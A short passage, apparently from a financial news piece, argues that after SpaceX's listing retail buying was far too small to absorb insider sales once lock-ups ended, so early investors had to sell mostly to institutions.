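Early investors can also sell later, once their lock-ups end, and the public may be buying by then. Individuals' net purchases of SpaceX stock peaked at $144.6 million on 16 June, the day it closed at its record high, but almost no insiders could sell then. The first large group could sell on 6 August, when their shares were worth nearly $100 billion. Even if individuals had matched their peak purchases every day from the listing until then, they would have spent less than $6 billion. That was far too little to buy out SpaceX's early investors, who had to find most of their buyers among institutions.
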